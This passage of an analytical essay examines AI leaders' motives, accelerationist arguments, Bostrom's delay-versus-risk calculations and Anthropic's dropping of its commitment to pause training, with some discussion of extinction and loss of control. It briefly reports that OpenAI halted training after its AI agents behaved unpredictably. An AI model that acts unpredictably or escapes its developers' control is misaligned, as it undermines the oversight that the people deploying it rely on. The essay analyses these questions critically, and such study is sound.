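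Longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the things that matter most morally, brings the two closer. If humanity survives, the people still to be born could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might do more good than curing a disease. Transhumanists often imagine the same long future, with people spread across space or living as software. Bostrom worked on both transhumanism and extinction risk, and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to human survival from 2005 to 2024.

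The two views conflict over speed. Someone who wants to avoid dying has a strong reason to hurry, since a cure developed after their death won't help them. A longtermist can accept a slower cure if the delay makes extinction less likely.

Effective accelerationists reject that trade. Their movement began online in 2022, and its name is a jibe at effective altruism. Its best-known statement is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He argues that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, because populations are levelling off and natural resources are limited. He wants markets to increase intelligence and energy until goods become abundant, and says accelerationists should make sure Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of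 murder", and counts existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among his enemies.

Kurzweil had treated his law as a fact about history. If people have to work to fulfil it, as Andreessen says, it is a goal, and others may reasonably choose a different one. Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is murder also assumes that faster AI would save more people than it killed, which Yudkowsky denies. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and would gain from fewer restrictions on them.

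### The TESCREAL thesis

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres treat seven movements as one bundle, named by an acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe and remake it. The Rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong, who try to reason better and often conclude that AI is the most important problem. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle made AGI seem an obvious goal, even though nobody can properly test a system for safety when it has no defined task. They would prefer that researchers build tools for specific purposes.

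Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Huxley was a committed eugenicist who became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959, and in *Transhumanism* he called for "quality of people, not mere quantity". Gebru and Torres also find the old attitudes among later transhumanists. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, Bostrom asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur; he apologised in 2023. In a 2002 paper, he listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, among possible threats to humanity's future. Gebru and Torres also note that the same people, organisations and donors appear in several of the seven movements.

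Transhumanists reply that they reject what made eugenics monstrous. Bostrom recounts in his history that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and he says that transhumanists want to offer safe enhancements to everyone. This difference matters because a person can refuse an offer. Gebru and Torres respond that free choices can still reproduce old prejudices about which people are better, for instance if all parents select against the same disabilities.

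Critics also object that the bundle groups together people who oppose one another. Globaia, which has published an outline of the seven ideologies, lists both Yudkowsky and Thiel as Rationalist figures. Thiel funded Yudkowsky's work, but in September 2025 he told an audience that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. Torres treats such quarrels as family disputes between people who all expect superintelligence to bring either utopia or extinction. That describes their shared expectations fairly, but it does little to help predict what they will do, because Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence and Andreessen wants them not to interfere.

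Many people who build AI may hold none of these beliefs. When Legg interviewed job applicants, he used to raise the arrival of AGI and its risks, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". In 2023 about 600 people, roughly a quarter of DeepMind's staff, belonged to its internal group for discussing AGI. Membership is a crude measure of belief, since people can join out of curiosity or believe in AGI without joining. Still, the figure suggests that founders' and funders' beliefs are a poor guide to what the staff believe.

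Sharing origins with eugenics doesn't make an idea false, either. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, and statisticians still use correlation. The history is a reason to check whether old prejudices survive in new proposals, but readers still need evidence to judge whether ageing is bad or AGI is dangerous.

### Becker's criticism

Becker does try to judge the ideas on the evidence. He discusses many of the same movements and argues that their predictions are mostly wrong. Kirkus Reviews notes that he groups them under the label "the ideology of technological salvation". He thinks Kurzweil mistook the way people remember history for a law of progress. We know many recent inventions and few ancient ones, so the milestones on any list will seem to come faster towards the present. Kurzweil's list also omits gunpowder, the railway and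 Newton's physics, none of which fit the curve.

Becker adds that exponential growth always ends. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 chip makers needed 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep up that pace. Kurzweil replies that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over. That has happened several times in computing, but Becker points out that nothing guarantees the next technology will arrive on time.

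The record since then is mixed. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that tiny machines would manufacture almost any product during the 2020s, and in 2009 that medicine would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. Neither has happened. His forecasts about AI have held up much better. Becker quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter" might be close. Progress sped up instead, and Hassabis now expects AGI at about the time Kurzweil predicted. Becker's criticism is therefore strongest against the transhumanist aims that involve changing the body, such as rejuvenation, or settling other planets. He considers a self-sustaining city on Mars effectively impossible because of the radiation, low gravity, lack of air and poisonous soil.

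Becker also has a moral objection. Kurzweil hopes intelligence will eventually spread through the universe and turn much of its matter into computers, and Becker asks who the "we" making that decision would be. The publisher of Becker's book goes further, describing these visions as "about oligarchic power". That claim fits the early history poorly, since Legg took up Kurzweil's forecast when most AI researchers dismissed it and it offered him little prospect of power or money. Page and Musk, however, were already billionaires when they argued about whether humanity should give way to machines, and each could spend a fortune acting on his answer.

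## How sincere are the stated motives?

A leader who wants to cure disease and one who only wants to be rich could give the same speech. To tell them apart, outsiders can compare what leaders say in public with what they say in private, and what they say now with what they said before they had much to gain. What leaders do is usually better evidence than what they say, especially when they give up something valuable or have to choose between the stated aim and their own interest.

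### Words in private and over time

Zuckerberg's private and public remarks about the dangers of AI match, so he probably meant them. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. In a 2016 interview, Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. But Metz also writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world, so he had a commercial reason to hold that view too.

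OpenAI's founders left a much fuller private record, including Brockman's journal and emails from 2017. Such records are less guarded than speeches, but founders also write emails to win arguments with each other. Outsiders see only the emails that lawsuits or leaks reveal.

Amodei was interested in charity long before Anthropic existed. In 2010, as a student, he was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to charity, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). He also explained publicly how he had directed $10,000 to VillageReach, a charity that improves access to vaccines, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). He had little to gain then from a reputation for generosity. This is good evidence that he wanted to help people, but it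 doesn't show that he builds AI for the same reason.

Altman has changed his message more. In February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" the only specific drawback he named was disruption to jobs. By November 2026 he was calling the race between AI companies "a bad thing" and asking for more caution, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He may have sincerely changed his mind, since the chatbots of 2023 mostly did as people asked. But his early warnings also suited a new laboratory that wanted to recruit worried researchers, and his later optimism suited a company with customers.

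### Choices that cost something

Anthropic has twice turned down business for reasons of safety or principle. In April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9 it publicly released Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the founders had delayed Mythos when "they felt they were leading the pack". If they were right, Anthropic had less to lose by waiting.

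In the other, more expensive case, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After talks broke down in February 2026, the government designated the company a risk to the national security supply chain. A federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Yet Anthropic has supplied Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since November 2024 through Palantir, whose software has military uses, including targeting. Anthropic's leaders accept military work, but they gave up some of it to keep their limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

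Altman's lack of a stake in OpenAI is harder to interpret. His salary there rose to $113,674 in 2024, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г* (2025). That is a tiny fraction of what a founder's shares would be worth, which suggests that he doesn't run the company for money. But he was already worth at least $2 billion by 2024, so he could afford to forgo more.

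Musk and Zuckerberg do worse on this test. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful AI systems, and he founded xAI the same year. Zuckerberg promises AI that will help people be better friends, but Meta spent years resisting shareholders who wanted it to do more for children's safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

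### A study of what leaders write

Pérez-Urbina studied leaders' words more systematically than a selection of quotations can. He first chose 19 people with the power to direct how AI develops. They included the chief executives and technology chiefs of Nvidia and of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, along with five partners at large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. They also included Musk and Zuckerberg, whom he chose for their public influence.

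In March 2025, he searched for book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words that these people had published since 2017. He found 32. He ranked the writers by how much and how often they had written, kept the seven who passed a set threshold, and chose two texts by each. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Suleyman and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that qualified, so the results don't cover them.

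Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences in two ways. He marked statements of trust in technology, such as the claim that it drives progress, and statements that contradicted them. He also marked how authors handled concerns about AI, for example by admitting a risk, proposing a remedy or dismissing the critics. He gave some labels double weight and adjusted the totals for length. From these he calculated two scores:

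- Adherence is the total for trust in technology minus the total for criticism of it. A negative score means the text is mostly critical.
- Balance is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum. It runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

For example, a text with 10 points for trust and 5 for criticism has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third.

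The 14 texts formed three overlapping groups. The first was enthusiastic and one-sided, with Andreessen's two essays at the extreme. The second was critical, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the most critical. Texts in the third group gave both sides similar weight, as Taneja did in a 2022 book chapter. In ten of the texts, the author promised a nearly utopian future and also described technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina argues that this combination makes huge investments look natural and critics look like enemies of progress. Andreessen admitted no risks in his manifesto, but in every other text the author admitted a risk and then defended or promoted technology.

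Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text. Pichai went from mild criticism in 2020 to strong enthusiasm in 2025, and Altman went from moderate to extreme enthusiasm within 2024. But with only two texts per author, an apparent change in belief may reflect a change of audience, as Pérez-Urbina warns. Altman wrote his first text for readers of *The Washington Post* and his second for his own website.

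The scoring is also biased, because a technical remedy for a risk adds two points for trust in technology, while a non-technical remedy adds two for criticism. Someone who proposes a better way to test dangerous models therefore scores higher on trust in technology, even if testing is the right answer. Pérez-Urbina lists other limits: the sample is centred on the United States, he could not measure how the texts affected readers, and leaders may not hold these beliefs consciously. An honest enthusiast and a cynical one would also get the same score for the same essay. He thinks even the more careful optimism of *Machines of Loving Grace* could help the industry keep overseeing itself, and he wants people to check such texts against companies' lobbying, products and investments.

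### Promises to give the money away

Amodei and his six Anthropic co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that rich people have an obligation to help with inequality and called the technology industry's contempt for philanthropy "cynical and nihilistic", according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the promise was worth $112 billion at Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share. The seven hold about 1.7 billion shares, based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the promise by about $1.4 billion.

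The founders had not distributed any of this money by late November 2026, according to Takvim. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so it would be unfair to read much into the delay.

The terms of the promise are a better reason for doubt. According to Anthropic's stock market filings, the promise is voluntary, can be revoked and has no timetable. Infobae adds that the money could go into private foundations or donor-advised funds, where it might sit for years before reaching a working charity. The founders could make a firmer commitment, as Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, did in 2025 when they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally.

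Even if the founders keep their promise, each will have about $4 billion at the offering price, and they will keep control of the company. They jointly direct a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and they keep it as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing, according to Impacto Castex's *Anthropic*. Giving away 80% would leave them with ten times that minimum. The promise is therefore some evidence that they don't mainly want money, but it is no evidence about whether they want power.

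Anthropic has also set aside about 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, a company it owns outright. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that, unlike a charitable foundation, the fund does not have to pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns.

Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg have all signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to donate at least half of one's fortune during life or by will. Altman and his husband joined in May 2024. The pledge is a moral commitment, not a contract (Valinsky, 2024, *OpenAI's Sam Altman vows to give away most of his wealth*). The combined wealth of the original American signers grew by 283% over 15 years, according to research cited in Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). This growth does not break the pledge, because signers may wait until they die to give, but nobody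 can tell while they are alive whether they will keep it.

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.5 million in 2024. Since the company restructured in 2025, the nonprofit has owned 26% of it, a stake then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI has promised that the nonprofit will spend $25 billion on health research and dealing with AI's effects.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI company leaders talk about human extinction because it is good for business. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to suit his own company. Expensive safety rules might do this by burdening small competitors more than a company that already has large safety and legal teams. Warnings about extinction can also work as advertising because they imply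 that the company's product is very powerful.

Most of the largest technology companies play down the danger of AI, though they ought to give the loudest warnings if the main reason for warning were to get strict rules that keep rivals out. In June 2023, Nadella told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven. Of the 19 people in Pérez-Urbina's study, 18 did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed a 2024 California bill that would have made safety measures compulsory for the largest models, which would be strange if they wanted strict rules.

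The timing of the warnings also fits badly with the idea that they are advertising. Altman gave his starkest warning months before OpenAI existed and became more cheerful as the company grew. Anthropic's prospectus introduced the company to investors and would have been a good place to advertise the danger, but the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had played it down and tried to sound normal. The prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks", but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) found the warning among nearly 100 pages of risk factors, where companies list all sorts of disasters to protect themselves from lawsuits.

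This reply is weaker for young companies. Microsoft and Meta have popular products and reputations to protect, while a laboratory with nothing to sell has to persuade investors that its technology will matter, so the same warning could have hurt Microsoft and helped OpenAI.

A warning can be both sincere and profitable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from years of experience with corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are worried but considers the company hypocritical. Shapira thinks that by building AI despite its fears, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

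### Other reasons to build AI

Money explains why Anthropic's founders might want to carry on better than it explains why they started. In 2021 investors valued the company at $461 million, about one three-thousandth of its value at the listing, according to Impacto Castex. The founders had left good jobs at OpenAI without knowing that they would each be worth $20 billion. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that the new fortunes at Anthropic might raise "egos", so money and status may matter more to its staff in future than they did at first.

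Rivalry helps explain why people who all promise to cure disease founded competing companies instead of pooling their money and researchers. Musk co-founded OpenAI after quarrelling with Page, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people in Silicon Valley think Amodei wants to control the technology and shut out competitors. But disagreement about safety is also an honest reason for founders to separate.

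Scientific curiosity fits the early careers of Hassabis and Amodei. Hassabis set out to build AGI when few investors were interested. Amodei was in high school in San Francisco during the dot-com boom and ignored it because, he says, he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth". Curiosity isn't necessarily reassuring, since a curious person may want to see what a superintelligence can do even if it is dangerous.

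Fear of death may motivate some leaders. Someone who expects to die of old age without AI could decide that a risky technology is worth the gamble if it might prevent that death. Altman has put money into life extension and is on a waiting list for brain preservation, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that it is why he runs OpenAI. The explanation fits Musk poorly, because he argues against very long lives and still builds AI quickly. Amodei's better-documented motive is grief for his father, who died of hepatitis C, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*.

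Leaders often say they fear that someone worse will build AI first. Musk worried about Google. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A leader who really has this motive should be willing to slow down if the feared rival does too, while one who mainly wants to win would see the rival's pause as an opportunity.

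### Would anyone in the job do the same?

Leaders with different motives might behave similarly because they need enormous amounts of money. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of the contracts, according to reporting quoted by thezvi. Spread evenly, that is $45–64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026. Anyone who ran Anthropic would have to sell a lot more AI, whether they wanted to cure Alzheimer's or get rich.

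Competition also pushes leaders to keep building. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. But thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. A sincere leader might carry on because stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else, but an insincere leader could give the same explanation for carrying on.

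Leaders who resist these pressures may not last. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares pressed for his return, and he was back within five days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned afterwards. If boards, investors and employees keep rewarding growth, the people left in charge will be those willing to race, whatever their reasons.

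However, circumstances don't explain everything. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms even though it needed revenue. Its founders also control more than half of the votes on most shareholder matters, which gives them more freedom to act on their beliefs than most chief executives have. A falling share price could still put pressure on them, especially through employees who own shares.

To separate motives from circumstances, researchers would need cases where one changes and the other doesn't. If a company replaced its leader and kept making the same decisions about safety and releases, the leader's motives probably mattered little. A binding agreement to slow every company would change the circumstances instead. Leaders who had raced only because of their rivals should support it and comply, while those who wanted to win would look for exceptions.

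Kreps says the "real test" of Anthropic's commitment will come when public benefit becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Delaying Mythos was a weak test because Anthropic's leaders believed they were ahead. Holding back a profitable model for months while a competitor was overtaking them would be much stronger evidence.

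## How can the promise of cures become an argument for unchecked power?

A wish to cure disease gives nobody a reason to escape oversight. A university or a health ministry could have the same wish and still answer to other people. But a company leader can combine it with claims about time and rivals, and it then starts to count against anyone who might slow the company down. Spelled out, the reasoning has six steps:

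1. Advanced AI would bring immense benefits, above all cures.
2. People die while they wait for it, so delay costs lives.
3. If we don't build it, someone else will.
4. We are more careful than they are.
5. So we must stay in the lead.
6. Whatever slows us down therefore does harm.

Leaders usually assert only some of these steps. Andreessen comes close to the last one when he calls delay a form of murder. Altman made a milder argument in October 2026. According to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, he defended lighter regulation by saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. He added that he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as losing control of AI.

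Someone can believe that AI will bring cures and that people will die if those cures are delayed, and still want strict oversight. The argument becomes a claim to exemption when it treats slowing the company as harmful in itself, because almost every real check takes time. A board has to meet, a court has to hear evidence, and a model may fail a safety test. On this view, all of these are harmful whatever they find. The belief that "we are more careful" makes the view easier to accept, since a leader who thinks he is already the most careful person involved will not expect to learn much from an inspector.

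Drug companies are in a similar position. The maker of a good drug can truthfully say that patients will die waiting for its trials to finish. But most drugs that enter human trials fail, and their makers also thought they were worth testing. Regulators require trials because they can't tell which drugs work from a company's confidence. Whether a check does harm overall depends on how often it stops something bad, which the six steps leave out.

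### What a delay costs

Suppose the most hopeful leaders are right and superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, so about 31 million people would die during a six-month delay. Human extinction would kill 8.2 billion. Since 31 million is about 0.4% of 8.2 billion, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.6%.

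| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 170,000 | 0.002 percentage points |
| Six months | 31 million | 0.4 percentage points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| Ten years | 620 million | 7.6 percentage points |

These figures depend on several assumptions. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the delay would lead to half as many deaths and would need to cut the risk by only 0.2 points. Slow clinical trials matter less. Even if cures took ten years to reach patients, a six-month delay would make them arrive six months later, and roughly as many people would miss out.

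The calculation also counts every death equally, although many of the people who will die in the next six months are old. If AI could give each person another ten years by curing their illnesses but not stopping ageing, the delay would lose 310 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion years. The delay would then save as many years as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points.

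The most disputable assumption is that a delay makes AI safer at all. Six months of safety research might remove a serious flaw, but a careless rival might also catch up in that time and make things worse.

The deaths that occur every day don't settle whether to hurry. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 20%, and that six more months of work would remove a tenth of it, should wait, because the risk would fall by two percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would have to believe that the same six months could remove more than a third of it to justify waiting. Two people can therefore value cures equally and still disagree about waiting, because they expect safety research to reduce the risk by different amounts.

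### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has given two very different estimates of how long a delay is worth accepting. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted the lives that humanity could create if it settled other stars. Even on his most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses the potential for over ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a slight delay loses only a tiny fraction of what people could have had, while extinction loses everything. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a six-month delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one twenty-millionth of a percentage point.

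In 2026 Nick Bostrom, considering only people who are already alive, compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The average person now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, Bostrom calculates, people would live another 1,400 years on average before dying from an accident or something similar. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

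The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it doesn't justify launching this year at a 50% risk if launching in five years would carry a 5% risk. It is also based on the assumption that a life 35 times as long is exactly 35 times as good. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, and he recommends somewhat longer waits when he allows for this.

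To find the best time to launch, Bostrom balances the people who die during the wait against the risk that safety work removes. His simplest formula for the best wait in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction from launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is about nine years, and if it starts at 5%, waiting isn't worthwhile. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

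The formula overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at one in 40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years that the average person has left. But 2.5% of 8.2 billion people is 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, which is lower because most of the world is still fairly young. With the real death rate, the eight-month wait in the example becomes about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it is still many times Bostrom's answer. His more elaborate models start from the same 2.5%.

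In those models, he also assumes that researchers will learn most about safety once they have the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until a company can launch AGI, then pausing, usually for months or a few years. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A leader who thinks anything that slows him down is harmful would not meet that condition.

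Success in medicine could also weaken the case for rushing towards superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, available within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence, and fewer would die in that time than die in ten years at today's rates. If Isomorphic Labs or Retro succeeds with specialised AI, one of the main reasons to rush will weaken.

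The two papers differ mainly in whose lives Bostrom counts. He had already written in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would put more weight on speed. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue for that view or endorse it all things considered, and that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

Such caveats can get lost when others pass the argument on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter that February under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). The heading was his summary of Bostrom, and not necessarily his own view. Haggstrom, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, thinks both Bostrom and Amodei argue for acceleration. He called this acceleration "abhorrent" and feared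 that an AI catastrophe would kill him before he turned 65.

A leader's own interests may favour even more risk. Binder (2021) modelled the same choice in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could look like a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to gamble more. A billionaire who hopes AI will save him from old age might therefore accept a risk that is too high for his grandchildren.

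### "Someone will build it anyway"

The race argument says that one must build a dangerous technology because less careful people will otherwise build it first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat accepted a version of it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. His fear was reasonable in 1939, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him.

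AI companies do have rivals, so the race argument has more support than Rotblat's guess about Germany. In early 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But each company is one of the competitors that keep the other from slowing down. If both leaders are right, they have a strong reason to want a rule that binds both companies. The race argument therefore supports a shared check at least as well as it supports having none, and Amodei drew this conclusion in September, when he called for the whole industry to slow down.

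Anthropic used the race argument to remove a check on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities. The original text said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrew the company's safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a new version of the policy on February 24, 2026.

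Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. If a careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

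In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove it was high. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the political mood had turned against regulation. Finally, some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could withstand the world's most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to put in place.

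Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it believes it has lost its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe and it has not yet matched them. It makes no such promise in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation the race argument describes and probably the one where a pause would be most needed. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in.

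Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to view it somewhat more favourably. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since that could force a costly pause. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would break. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

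Williams and Freund's remaining objections are about who checks Anthropic. The company sets most of its own safety goals and judges its own progress, and it must get outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. They think it could have promised more without giving up much, for instance by requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

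Other critics felt misled. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily have got the impression that it had bound itself. One critic who replied to Karnofsky recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and saying outsiders should hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the blogger thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

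A rule that a company imposes on itself is useful mainly when the company would rather break it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals pulled ahead. It removed the rule anyway, for reasons its leaders may sincerely believe, and nobody outside the company could stop it.

Kaplan's claim that a pause helps nobody also looks less certain than it did in February. UNIAN's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ* reports that OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September 2026 after its AI agents behaved unpredictably. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman has said that OpenAI also halted a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. OpenAI was still one of the leading companies in November, so a company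 can evidently pause briefly and stay among the leaders, though a pause of several years might be different.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Every AI company leader can believe that his own company is the most careful, but at most one of them can be right.

Even if all AI developers were careful and wanted only to help, too many risky steps would still go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five developers are each considering a step that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one of them takes the step. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. If the original five face three such decisions, the chance of at least one mistake is 79%. In general, if each of N developers has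 a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The formula assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. In practice they read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they may share blind spots. If all five always erred together, the chance would be only 10%. But the formula leaves out competition. A developer who expects a rival to go ahead may lower its standards, which raises p for everyone.

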